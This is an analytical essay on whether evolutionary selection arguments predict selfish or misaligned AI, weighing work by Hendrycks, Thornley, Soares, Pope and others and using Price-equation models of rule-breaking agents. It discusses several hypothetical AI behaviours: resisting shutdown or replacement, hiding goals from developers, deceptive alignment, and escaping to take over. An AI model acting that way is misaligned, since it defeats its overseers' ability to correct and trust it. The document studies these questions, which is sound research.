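The second step usually goes unstated because the same word is used throughout. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, blurred the two senses in an interview recorded between 2016 and 2019. He said that if highly capable AIs are not programmed correctly, natural selection will "favor those systems that prioritize their own survival above all else". Priorities are motives, but selection depends on effects, so a system that never thinks about its own survival may outlast one that thinks of nothing else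 if people find the first more useful.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who works on AI alignment, made the missing step explicit in March 2023. Thornley was replying, under the initials EJT, to *AI and Evolution* (2023), Dan H's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing Hendrycks's paper. Thornley calls altruism in the biological sense "evolutionary" and contrasts it with "functional" altruism, behaviour that comes from caring about others' welfare for its own sake.

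A loving parent is a functional altruist, but Thornley counts the parent's care as selfish in the evolutionary sense because it doesn't lower the parent's fitness. A babysitter who spends long hours looking after a stranger's baby purely for the money is functionally selfish. But the work is evolutionarily altruistic if it helps the baby reach maturity and makes the babysitter less likely to have children.

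The same distinction could apply to AI. Thornley's reply suggests that people are more likely to keep and copy AIs that seem to care about human welfare. If so, an AI that really cares may gain fitness by caring, and indifference may reduce fitness. Under West and colleagues' stricter definitions, this would be mutual benefit if the humans gained too. Either way, the AI's success would give no reason to call it selfish in the ordinary sense.

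One objection is that a selfish AI could pretend to care. Thornley replies that an AI that does care could be just as fit as the pretender, so natural selection alone gives no reason to expect pretenders to predominate. Thornley adds that pretending takes patience, skill at deception and situational awareness, and developers might be able to remove selfish AIs before they acquire these. The first reply is sound but offers limited reassurance. If people select only on appearances, selection favours neither the AI that cares nor the one that pretends, and which is more common will depend on something else, such as how developers train their models.

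Hendrycks also argues that selection will shape motives. He imagines AIs that can edit their own values. Any that valued something besides fitness, such as beauty or human happiness, would spend resources on it and lose ground to those that cared only about propagation. He calls this "fitness convergence". Thornley replies to a similar argument that an AI that cares about people could see that it was in a race, put everything into copying itself, and turn to human welfare once the competition had eased. Thornley accepts that the race would waste some resources. The reply also assumes that the competition does ease and that the AI's values survive until then. If the race never ended, the AI would do little for the people it cared about.

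Thornley also doubts that selection will favour evolutionarily selfish AIs. Within a group, egoists do better than altruists, but a group of altruists may do better than a group of egoists if it can keep egoists out. Thornley thinks AIs might manage this more easily than animals by reading each other's source code. They would also have reason to make sure that any AIs they built shared their goals, so an altruistic group would be less likely to produce egoists.

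For now, this is less promising than it sounds, because a modern model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and researchers can't reliably read motives from them. Such groups also might not include humans. A group of AIs could be generous to its own members and indifferent to everyone else, as Hendrycks expects.

### Do looser rules help an agent spread?

One of Hendrycks's arguments for worry doesn't depend on how anyone defines selfishness. It concerns side-constraints, which are limits on how an agent may pursue its task. In his example, one firm's agent must never break the law and a competitor's must only avoid getting caught. The second agent can do everything the first can do and more. In symbols, if the lawful actions *L* are part of the full set of actions *A*, then

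max(payoff in *A*) ≥ max(payoff in *L*).

Thornley compares the second agent to David Hume's "sensible knave", who behaves honestly except when cheating is safe and profitable, and agrees that the point has some merit.

The inequality implies that the second agent will do at least as well as the first if it always picks its best option and nobody treats it differently for having the extra options, but either condition may fail.

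First, the agent may misjudge the chance of exposure. Suppose a hidden offence would earn a firm $100,000, but exposure would wipe out that gain and cost a further $5 million. The offence pays on average only if the chance of exposure is below about 2%. An agent that puts the chance at 1% expects a gain of $49,000 per offence. If the true chance is 5%, the firm loses an average of $155,000 per offence and would have done better with the stricter rule.

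Copying adds to the risk. If a hundred copies of a model each commit one offence, and each offence has an independent 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 63%. Customers who learn of it may stop using all hundred copies, since each would behave the same way. A wild animal that takes a risk doesn't usually endanger every other animal with the same genes.

Other people's reactions matter even more, because fines alone can't put the strict agent ahead of a competitor that judges risks correctly. If the fine is high enough, the competitor also obeys the law, and the two do equally well. The strict agent wins only if people penalise agents for being willing to break the law or reward them for being unwilling. For example, a firm that needs an agent to handle its payments has good reason to avoid one whose rule is not to get caught, because that agent might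 apply the same rule when dealing with the firm.

Dog breeding has penalties of this kind. Boudry and Friederich point out that people often kill dogs that show aggression towards humans, or stop them from breeding. After a single bite, a dog may have no more puppies, so readiness to bite can lower its fitness even if biting sometimes gets it what it wants. Breeders of fighting dogs, however, reward similar behaviour. The effect of an extra option on fitness therefore depends on what the people in charge want and notice.

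Hendrycks accepts part of this, since he expects harmful methods to spread as long as humans don't detect them. His argument is therefore best read as a conditional forecast that looser rules help an agent spread where offences are rarely detected, penalties are small and customers can't tell which rule an agent follows. Researchers can investigate each condition in a particular industry. For example, an auditor can read an agent's written instructions, though it is harder to establish how faithfully the model follows them.

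Even where the forecast holds, it concerns AIs' rules rather than their motives. Thornley points out that an AI that cares about people might also break a rule of honesty to protect them. It might deceive its developers so that it could escape and take over the world before a selfish AI did. An AI can therefore have loose rules without being selfish, but humans lose control whether it is selfish or not.

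### Hidden selfishness

People who expect developers to discard selfish AIs often meet the reply that such AIs will hide what they are. As an argument that selection makes AIs selfish, this reply runs as follows:

1. Developers discard AIs that show signs of selfishness.
2. AIs want to avoid this for selfish reasons, so they hide their selfishness. *(Faulty step)*
3. So developers can't stop selection from making AIs selfish.

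Boudry and Friederich object that an AI must already be selfish before it can hide its selfishness, and that this threatens to make the argument circular. They call an AI selfish if its unconditional goals include its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, whatever its designers want. The argument was supposed to explain how AIs come to have such goals, but its second step assumes that they already have them.

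The objection is right about the argument as it stands, but the argument need not be circular if something other than selection produces the first selfish AI. In animals, mutation produces the first instance of a trait, and selection then affects how common the trait becomes. A model might acquire a selfish goal by imitating human text or through a badly chosen reward in training. Hendrycks says in his appendix that if an agent has some selfish traits, training may struggle to remove them, because the agent can tell when to behave well. That claim isn't circular, but it doesn't show that selection made the agent selfish.

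Boudry and Friederich say that for selection to play that role, the deception would have to continue over many generations of AI systems, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever responding effectively. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They don't rule out a catastrophe caused by a deceptive AI that became selfish in some other way, but natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

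Concealment also gives a selfish AI less of an advantage than it may seem to. If the AI acts exactly like a well-behaved one whenever anyone is watching, people will copy the two equally often. The selfish AI gains an advantage only by doing something unobserved that leads to more copies of it, such as sabotaging a competitor or copying itself to another computer. A forecaster therefore has to show both that selfish AIs can avoid detection and that their hidden behaviour makes them spread.

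### Instrumental convergence

The argument from instrumental convergence might avoid this circularity, because it doesn't start from selfishness or evolution. An AI trying to cure a disease has reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal from changing, since a future version with a different goal might stop looking for the cure. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument outside the scope of their paper, but they quote Steve Omohundro's 2008 prediction that AIs would have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their designers built them otherwise.

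An AI of this kind might hide its intentions without being selfish in the ordinary sense. Suppose it wants to cure the disease by a method its developers would forbid. If it expects them to retrain it once they find out, it has reason to keep quiet, even though it cares only about the patients. The faulty step about hidden selfishness then still requires an assumption, but only the weaker one that the AI's goal differs from what its developers want.

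In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts the convergence argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2014, but stresses that it applies only to systems that act on final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake. Being able to reason about such goals isn't enough. For example, a model can write an excellent plan for a character in a novel to stay in power without having any plan of its own. Drexler thinks many writers drop this condition and apply the argument to every sufficiently intelligent system.

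A chess program shows why the condition matters. Boudry and Friederich note that we can describe such a program as trying to win, but its goal is confined to the game, and it has no model of itself or its effects on the world. Unplugging the computer would stop it from winning, but however well it plays, it does nothing to prevent this, because it chooses only among chess moves. Drexler makes the related point that using reinforcement learning to train a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all.

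Drexler proposes dividing up the work so that no single AI system pursues a goal of its own. Some models would draft alternative plans, others would assess them, people would choose, and further models would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources. He argues that this arrangement could achieve very ambitious results, though he says it would reduce the risks, not eliminate them. If developers do build agents that pursue long-term goals, the convergence argument applies to those agents however they came to exist.

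Thornley has made part of the argument mathematically precise. *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is about how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley's three theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to influence the button, even when they have to give something up to do so.

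Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 4 if someone presses its shutdown button, and thinks the two equally likely. On average it expects 7 units. If it can give up one unit to cut the chance of a press to 10%, its expectation rises to 8.4, so it will do so. Designers could try to remove this incentive by making shutdown more rewarding, but if they set its value at 16, the agent will give up units to have the button pressed. Its incentive to influence the button disappears only if shutdown is worth exactly 10 units.

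One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, just as a person torn between two careers may stay torn even if one offers slightly higher pay.

The calculation also makes instrumental convergence different from the comparison with animals. An evolved survival instinct pushes an animal to stay alive, whereas an agent that reasons about its goal may resist shutdown or seek it, depending on which serves the goal better.

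### Calling it self-preservation

The last kind of circle begins with the description of the evidence:

1. Natural selection gives animals a drive to preserve themselves, so AI shaped by selection should have one too.
2. In a test, a model acts to prevent its developers from replacing it.
3. The model did this out of a drive to preserve itself, as an animal would. *(Faulty step)*
4. So the test confirms that selection has given AI a survival drive.

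Calling the behaviour "self-preservation" is harmless if it means only that the model did something that would have kept it running. The reasoning becomes circular when the label is also used to explain the behaviour. Laboratory tests for self-preservation can show what a model does in a given situation, but several quite different causes might produce the same behaviour.

A model might resist replacement because it imitates human text, a cause Drexler calls the "mimicry channel". It might also resist for instrumental reasons, if it is trying to finish a task that replacement would interrupt. Or training may have rewarded it for finishing tasks despite obstacles, so that it treats replacement as one more obstacle.

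These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model is imitating human text, it should resist more when the situation closely resembles a familiar story and less when researchers describe the same facts in dry, technical terms. If it is protecting a task, it should stop resisting once the task is finished or another system has reliably taken it over. If it has a general survival drive, it should resist in many situations, even when resisting gets in the way of the task.

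None of these results would show that selection produced the behaviour. To show that, researchers would need to compare successive versions of a model and find that developers or customers had kept the ones that resisted replacement more often, partly because of that resistance.

Calling a behaviour "mimicry" can also seem to explain it when it doesn't. Someone might dismiss every worrying result as imitation, on the grounds that AI has no evolved drives, and then cite that imitation as proof that it has none. Drexler doesn't go that far, since he says learned patterns can produce problematic behaviour. If an agent deletes the program meant to replace it, the program is gone whether the agent was imitating a fictional character or protecting itself, though the cause matters a great deal for preventing a repeat.

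## Human evolution as evidence about trained AI

The examples of lions and cuckoos are meant to show that AI will resemble evolved creatures. The most influential biological example in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is human evolution, which is instead meant to show that an AI trained for one goal might end up with another. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring genes that left more copies, yet humans use contraception and devote much of their lives to things other than reproduction. The goal an AI ends up with could be selfish, generous or merely odd.

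The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection shaped human brains by favouring genes that left more copies in later generations.
2. Humans don't aim to spread their genes. They want things that used to have that effect, such as sex and sweet food, and they go on wanting them when the effect disappears.
3. Developers shape AI models in a similar way, by repeatedly favouring whatever scores well on some measure.
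4. So a model may come to want something other than what its developers trained it for, and the difference may appear only when its circumstances change.

Writers on the subject usually call the measure in the first premise inclusive genetic fitness. It counts an individual's own offspring and also the help it gives to relatives, because relatives carry many of the same genes.

### From contraception to the "sharp left turn"

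*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument a technical form. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible options for those that score well by some internal standard. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap isn't one, even though it keeps water in the bottle. A training program is an optimiser because it searches for good weights, and the model it produces may be one too, if the model works by comparing plans. The paper calls the training program the base optimiser and a model of this kind a mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser's goal is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, not one that a person wrote.

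Suppose developers train an agent in mazes where every door is red, and give it one point for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for anything red will score equally well. They behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, so the developers can't tell from the training scores which agent they have. In the human case, evolution is the base optimiser and the brain is the mesa-optimiser. A couple who decide not to have children are like the red-seeking agent when it walks past a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny, but they offer it as an illustration and "to some extent, an existence proof".

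Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), turned the illustration into a forecast. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which some AI eventually masters subjects far removed from its training, such as bioengineering, but its good behaviour doesn't carry over. Our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't have reasoned about genes. Humans can reason about genes, but they still enjoy food and have used their intelligence to invent condoms. Soares imagines a company that trains an AI to let its operators remove it from video games, and decides that alignment is easy. Once the AI can reason well about the wider world, it realises that a shutdown would interfere with its aims and begins to resist.

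In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, it appears in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a liking for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, but stopped doing so once people invented foods like Oreos. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also teaches the example, alongside a non-biological case in which a program learned to tell dogs from cats by whether their fur was white, because that worked on its training pictures.

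### Was fitness ever the goal?

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews the main replies to Soares. In one, Kaj Sotala argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't the goal of selection.

A breeder who likes pale moths might start with 36 pale ones, 48 of middling colour and 16 dark ones, then breed from all the pale moths, 36 of the middling ones and 8 of the dark ones. If each moth that breeds contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the gene variant for paleness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, and the variant for darkness from 80 to 2,600. Their fitnesses are therefore 45 and 32.5. These figures reflect how much the breeder favoured paleness, but the breeder wanted pale moths and needn't have thought about fitness.

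The trait that selection favours can also change in the wild. Dark peppered moths did better in sooty English cities because birds had trouble seeing them, and pale ones did better again when the air cleared. Sotala thinks selection gave humans many separate desires, including a desire for children, and that humans still have them. He cites a 2022 survey in which only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Weighing children against other things is not new either, since some foraging peoples limited their families by infanticide or neglect.

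Defenders of the analogy reply that birds and soot didn't favour moth colours at random. The successful colour at each stage was the one that helped moths survive and reproduce, so reproduction describes the process better than any list of colours. They also think infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception, because pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of the mother's energy.

More importantly, they say, the argument doesn't need a single goal. Old desires can lead to new actions when people reason about how to satisfy them. Compassion and the fear of death are ancient, but they led people to eradicate smallpox only recently. Sotala answers that our distant ancestors would have understood the motive and might have approved. If an AI extended its values to new situations in this way, its developers would generally be pleased.

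By the end of this exchange, the two sides agree that a trained system may depart from its original purpose when conditions change. Sotala still rejects the stronger claim that human history shows the departure will be catastrophic.

Natural selection also faced an obstacle that AI developers may not. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that selection couldn't have directed human motives at genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns what people mean by "honesty" early in training, so its developers have a concept to direct its motives towards. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, published in January 2026 under the name peralice, adds that no genome could reliably produce adults who care about a goal as abstract as genetic fitness,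 whatever their upbringing. If selection couldn't have succeeded, its failure is weak evidence about what developers can do.

### Have humans failed by evolution's standard?

Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, regards humans as a triumph of alignment. On a scale where a typical great ape species scores 1 for spreading its genes, he puts humans above 10,000. He thinks only this score matters, not whether people think about genes when they eat or have sex. If intelligent species tended to lose interest in reproducing, he would expect to find traces of those that died out, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant. But the lack of ruins is weak evidence unless other species became intelligent enough to build cities, and we know of none that did.

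A reader called TekhneMakre objected that Cannell had chosen the wrong score. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose carriers of a gene leave slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy slightly lowers everyone's reproduction. The gene will spread through the whole species even if the species shrinks or dies out. Cannell replied that competition between larger groups works against such genes. TekhneMakre thinks this competition is far weaker than competition between genes within a species.

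By TekhneMakre's standard, people neglect obvious opportunities. In *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who cared above all about spreading their genes would pay the sperm banks. They also imagine a treatment that replaces all of a person's DNA with other molecular machinery and makes the person immune to disease. They expect that many parents would be delighted for their children to have it, which suggests that parents love children and don't care about genes. Peralice disputes this inference, arguing that selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them, so parents whose traits persisted in another form would still be doing what selection favours.

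Katja Grace, in a 2024 essay that Byrnes also discusses, suggests a broader standard: natural selection in the widest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas and tools, and humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies. Readers saw two difficulties. First, staying in existence helps with almost any goal, so humans would probably want it whether or not selection had successfully passed on its "goal". Second, an AI that resembled humans in this respect would be good at surviving, which is not what its developers want.

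These disputes are hard to settle because nobody gave evolution a goal. If we choose the standard after seeing the result, we can make humans a success or a failure by definition. AI developers can avoid this problem by writing down what a system is for before they train it, then checking whether the trained system does it.

### Why human abilities rose so suddenly

Soares's forecast is partly about speed. Humans overtook other animals in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and he expects AI to make a comparable leap. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks.

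In Pope's account, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a generation of 20 years, while selection acts once. When humans began to teach their children, some of this learning could accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

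AI developers don't discard learning on this scale. Pope says the most effective known way to turn computing power into ability is to train one large model rather than millions of tiny ones. He concludes that developers can't make a similar gain by preserving learning they now waste. Pope still thinks AI could advance quickly if AI systems sped up AI research, and they already do a growing share of it at the leading companies. But he expects this progress to be less abrupt than the human leap, and he thinks developers can run experiments along the way to check whether their alignment methods still work.

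Pope's history may be too simple. Many young animals imitate their parents, and beavers leave dams to their offspring, so some of what animals learned or built has always outlived them. Culture may have started growing quickly because of language, fire or something else. Until we know more about how that growth began, we can't be sure that nothing similar could happen with AI.

Byrnes thinks Pope explains how people pass on ideas but leaves out how they judge them and build on the good ones. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that the AI models then available couldn't do all of this to any significant degree, and he expected a transition when they could. AI has since proved famous mathematical conjectures, so part of that transition may already have happened.

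Pope also objects to using the contraception example as evidence about goals, because it treats modern humans as a trained system that has moved to a new environment. Every human brain starts learning afresh, and modern brains learn from modern surroundings. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two models trained on different data, and we should expect them to behave differently. To learn how a trained AI will act in new situations, we would need to observe a single trained system as it encounters them.

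### What corresponds to training?

Whether Pope is right depends on which part of the human story corresponds to training an AI. There are two common ways of matching them:

| Human case | If training is like evolution | If training is like lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training program adjusts the weights | Developers try out different designs |
| Genome | The model's weights | The training code, including the reward |
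| Learning during life | The model picks things up during a task | The training program adjusts the weights |
| Adult brain | The model partway through a task | The model's weights after training |

Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares training to evolution. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's score and adjusts the weights accordingly. Buckman notes that, under a few assumptions, selection also moves each trait in the direction that raises fitness. He acknowledges that large models have more weights than human DNA could hold, and that a model starting a task is much more capable than a newborn baby.

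Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that you do get what you train for. They compare training to lifetime learning rather than to evolution. Selection can alter only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in the network that produces the behaviour. In their example, a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

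Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two processes differ in this way but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they put the capacity of the human genome at about 750 megabytes, too little for a complete guide to lying. Genes that made people real friends, they argue, were a simple way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce a model that seems friendly but isn't.

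Direct training gives developers finer control, but only over behaviour they can observe and score. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope argues that evolution couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream, while developers can penalise an AI for misbehaving. Penalties help with the misbehaviour developers find, but they don't show why a model behaves well the rest of the time, and neither does the size of the human genome.

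Comparing training to lifetime learning still leaves some cause for worry. Byrnes, who prefers that comparison, illustrates it with a demigod called Ev who designed the human brain 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to spread their genes, so she gave them an ability to learn, a dislike of pain and a taste for sugar. She tested the design in Africa and then left. If she came back today, she would find people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds in video games. Programmers who choose an AI's rewards might be just as surprised by an AI that keeps learning and inventing. Unlike Ev, they can stay and supervise, but Byrnes doubts that they will keep up with the AI.

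### What one case can establish

One example is enough to show that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that pursues another, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much.

But one example can't show how often this happens. Suppose someone begins by treating every rate of divergence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. On average they expect a rate of 50%, and after one case of divergence they should expect 67%. Someone who began at 10%, with as much confidence as ten earlier cases would justify, should move only to about 18%. Most of the difference between their final estimates comes from where they started. The calculation also treats humans as a random sample, but people chose the example because the divergence is striking.

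Other species might supply more cases. Their behaviour still mostly serves reproduction, so we could count each one as a success. But no other species has transformed its surroundings as humans have, so the others may have had less opportunity to diverge from serving reproduction.

Direct evidence about AI is better still. As peralice observes, nobody would estimate casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine from the average for past wars when there are reports from the war itself. In 2005 a comparison with evolution might reasonably have been part of a forecast about AI, but researchers can now train models and see how they behave in unfamiliar conditions.

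The human case is also poor support for the fear that an AI will pursue one strange goal regardless of the consequences. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) stresses that humans have an immense variety of drives, which often conflict, and no single goal that governs the rest. If AI turned out like us, it would have mixed motives. The paper also concludes that truly intelligent AI must be equally flexible, but the human example alone can't establish that. The paper's better argument is that language models learn from texts that express many different values.

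### Arguments that don't need evolution

A reader of *The Evolution Argument Sucks* restated the main worry without mentioning evolution. A good training score shows that a model has found some way of scoring well, but not which way. Developers therefore can't be confident about how the model will act in new conditions until they have studied it further.

The maze with red doors was imaginary, but researchers have seen the same kind of error in practice. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. It failed at the task the researchers intended, but every successful route in training had led to that corner, so anyone who had studied the routes could have predicted the mistake.

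Hubinger and colleagues describe a case in which good scores would be even less informative. A model might understand what its developers want and behave accordingly during training, but only as a means to some other goal. They call this deceptive alignment, and their reasoning about it does not depend on the example of humans inventing contraception.

Soares also makes an argument that doesn't depend on human history. Very different training tasks all reward accurate beliefs and good planning, because mistaken beliefs cause failures in any subject. No similar pressure pushes every capable system towards the goal its developers prefer. A model could therefore become good at almost everything while keeping whatever goal its training happened to give it, and with most goals, it would have reason to avoid being shut down.

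Some of Byrnes's critics think good behaviour should spread to new situations more easily than ability does, because it is easier to know what we want than how to achieve it. For example, nearly everyone is against making a new plague, though few people know how to make one. A model that had learned this preference could apply it to methods that no human has thought of. Byrnes agrees that this would work if the model were firmly committed to respecting what people want, but he doubts the commitment would last as the model's discoveries changed its ideas and gave it new options.

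## Mathematics: working out which traits selection favours

Human evolution bears on what goals training might give a single model. How common that model becomes is a separate matter, because it depends on how many copies people make and run. Rather than assume that selfish models will win, a forecaster can take one setting at a time and answer six questions about it. Suppose the setting is a market for AI agents that do firms' bookkeeping:

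1. Which systems make up the population? Here, all the bookkeeping agents that firms in one country rent this year.
2. What counts as a copy? An agent running next year counts as a copy of the agent whose version its developer reused or started from.
3. Who or what decides how many copies there are? Customers renew or cancel, and developers can withdraw an agent.
4. Which traits vary? Some agents always keep the tax rules, and others break them when it pays.
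5. How does each trait pass to the next version? Developers copy the weights, but they may retrain them first.
6. How does each trait change the number of copies? Breaking the rules might win customers by lowering their tax bills, or lose them by getting them fined.

The sixth answer could go either way, and only evidence about the market can settle it.

These questions apply whether nature or a person does the selecting. The population geneticist George Price wanted a single theory for both. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995), published twenty years after his death, compares two meanings of "selection". Someone who selects seven apples from a dozen ends up with part of the original set, whereas in Darwin's kind of selection the offspring are new individuals. Price's definition covers both cases. It requires a starting set, a later set whose members each correspond to a member of the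 first, and amounts in the later set that depend on some property in the first. He also applied it to the composer Mussorgsky, who wrote music about some of the pictures at an exhibition and gave some of them more bars than others.

Such a broad definition leaves the forecaster some choices. A new model trained on an older model's answers can count as its descendant, even though the two share no weights. The forecaster also has to choose between counting designs and counting running copies. Suppose nine small models flatter their users and one large model doesn't, but the large one accounts for 90% of running copies. Flattery is then common among designs but rare among running copies. The forecaster can use either count, as long as they use it consistently.

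A prediction also has to include the environment. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that there are no laws about which traits selection favours because being big, for example, isn't generally better than being small. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, replied that such comparisons leave out the environment, which includes the weather, other species and the rest of the population. Once we specify it, we can state general laws. One comes from the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the ratio of sons to daughters. If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise and mating is random, parents gain by having offspring of whichever sex is in the minority.

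Sober gives a similar law for altruism. Suppose individuals meet in pairs, and an altruist loses an amount of fitness *c* so that its partner gains *b*. Altruism will probably increase if *r* > *c*/*b*, where *r* is the chance that an altruist's partner is also an altruist, minus the chance that a selfish individual's partner is an altruist. If those chances are 70% and 30%, *r* is 0.4, which is greater than *c*/*b* when the partner gains three times what the altruist loses. Fodor was right to reject statements like "natural selection favours selfishness" that don't specify an environment.

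### The Price equation

Price also found the equation that turns answers to the six questions into a prediction. It divides the change in a trait's average into a part that comes from selection and a part that comes from changes in transmission, between a variant and its descendants:

change in average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change in transmission

In symbols,

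Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + E[(*w*/*w̄*) Δ*z*].

Here *z* is the value of the trait, *w* is fitness, and a bar marks an average. Relative fitness, *w*/*w̄*, is 1.2 for a variant that leaves 20% more copies than average. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and it is negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. E is an average over the population. The transmission term gives more weight to variants with more descendants.

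Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let *q* be the share of the population that belongs to a certain type, and *q′* the share of the next generation that descends from that type. Let *z* be the type's trait value and *z′* the average value among its descendants. The change in the overall average is the sum of *q′z′* over all types, minus the sum of *qz*. If we subtract the sum of *q′z* and add it back, we get

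Δ*z̄* = Σ(*q′* − *q*)*z* + Σ*q′*(*z′* − *z*).

Since *q′* equals *q* × *w*/*w̄*, the sum containing *q′* − *q* is the covariance, and the sum containing *z′* − *z* is the transmission term. *q′* groups members of the new generation by their ancestry, not by their behaviour.

Suppose half of the bookkeeping agents keep the rules and half break them. Give rule-breakers a trait value of 1 and rule-keepers 0, so that the average is the share of rule-breakers. With no checks, a rule-keeper leaves 1.0 copies on average and a rule-breaker 1.2. Out of every 100 agents, the 50 rule-keepers leave 50 copies and the 50 rule-breakers leave 60, so rule-breakers are now 60 out of 110, or 54.5%. The equation gives the same result. Average fitness is 1.1, and the covariance of the trait with relative fitness is 0.05/1.1, a rise of about 4.5 percentage points.

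If the developer catches half of the rule-breakers and withdraws them before anyone can copy them, the rule-breakers' average fitness falls to 0.6. They leave 30 copies against the rule-keepers' 50, and their share drops to 37.5%. Each rule-breaker that escapes still leaves more copies than a rule-keeper does, but selection now works against rule-breaking. The two groups have equal fitness when the detection rate *d* satisfies 1.2(1 − *d*) = 1.0, so *d* is one in six.

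Retraining changes transmission instead. Suppose the developer withdraws nothing, but retraining turns half of the rule-breakers' copies into rule-keepers. Rule-breakers still leave 60 of the 110 copies, but only 30 of those, or 27.3% of the total, break the rules.

| | Rule-breakers' fitness | Change from selection | Change in transmission | Rule-breakers' new share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1.2 | +4.5 points | 0 | 54.5% |
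| Half caught and withdrawn | 0.6 | −12.5 points | 0 | 37.5% |
| No checks, half retrained | 1.2 | +4.5 points | −27.3 points | 27.3% |

Withdrawal and retraining differ more when the developer applies them weakly. Suppose the developer reaches only one rule-breaker in twelve each year. If it withdraws them, rule-breakers still leave 1.1 copies on average, so they eventually take over. If it retrains them, the rule-breakers' share settles at half, where retraining removes as many each year as selection adds. Either method eliminates rule-breakers only if the developer reaches more than one in six each year.

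Transmission can also undo the effect of selection. Suppose the developer again withdraws half of the rule-breakers, but customers then adjust their new agents, and the adjustments loosen the rules of two in five rule-keepers. The share of rule-breakers rises from 37.5% to 62.5%, even though selection worked against them. A forecast based only on which agents survived would get the direction of change wrong.

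### What the equation leaves open

The equation did not supply the fitness of 1.2 or the detection rate. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismiss it as a mathematical tautology and complain that it can fool people into thinking they have modelled something when they haven't. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the secret of success is to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that the equation is true by definition, and believes he was the first to call it a mathematical tautology, but he defends it as a way of restating a change so that its parts are easier to see.

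This defence is fair as long as nobody treats the restatement as evidence. The equation shows that retraining and withdrawal have different effects, but a forecaster still has to find out how well each works.

Frank also accepts that the general form of the equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through many generations. If the rule-breakers kept their advantage for ten years, they would grow from half of the population to 86%. But once cheating became common, tax inspectors might pay more attention, or cheating might no longer give customers an edge over competitors who also cheated. Game theory deals with such cases, in which a strategy's success depends on what everyone else is doing.

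Given records of which versions descended from which, we can also use the equation to calculate what their fitnesses must have been. But these fitnesses measure which versions became more common, and that may have had little to do with how well they performed. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation to learning algorithms as well as to living things, and notes that the changes an algorithm makes needn't follow the best direction for improving performance.

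### Does selection raise average fitness?

Fitness can itself take the place of the trait in the Price equation. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, a measure of how much it differs between individuals. If descendants have the same fitness as their ancestors, the equation becomes

change in average fitness = Var(*w*)/*w̄*.

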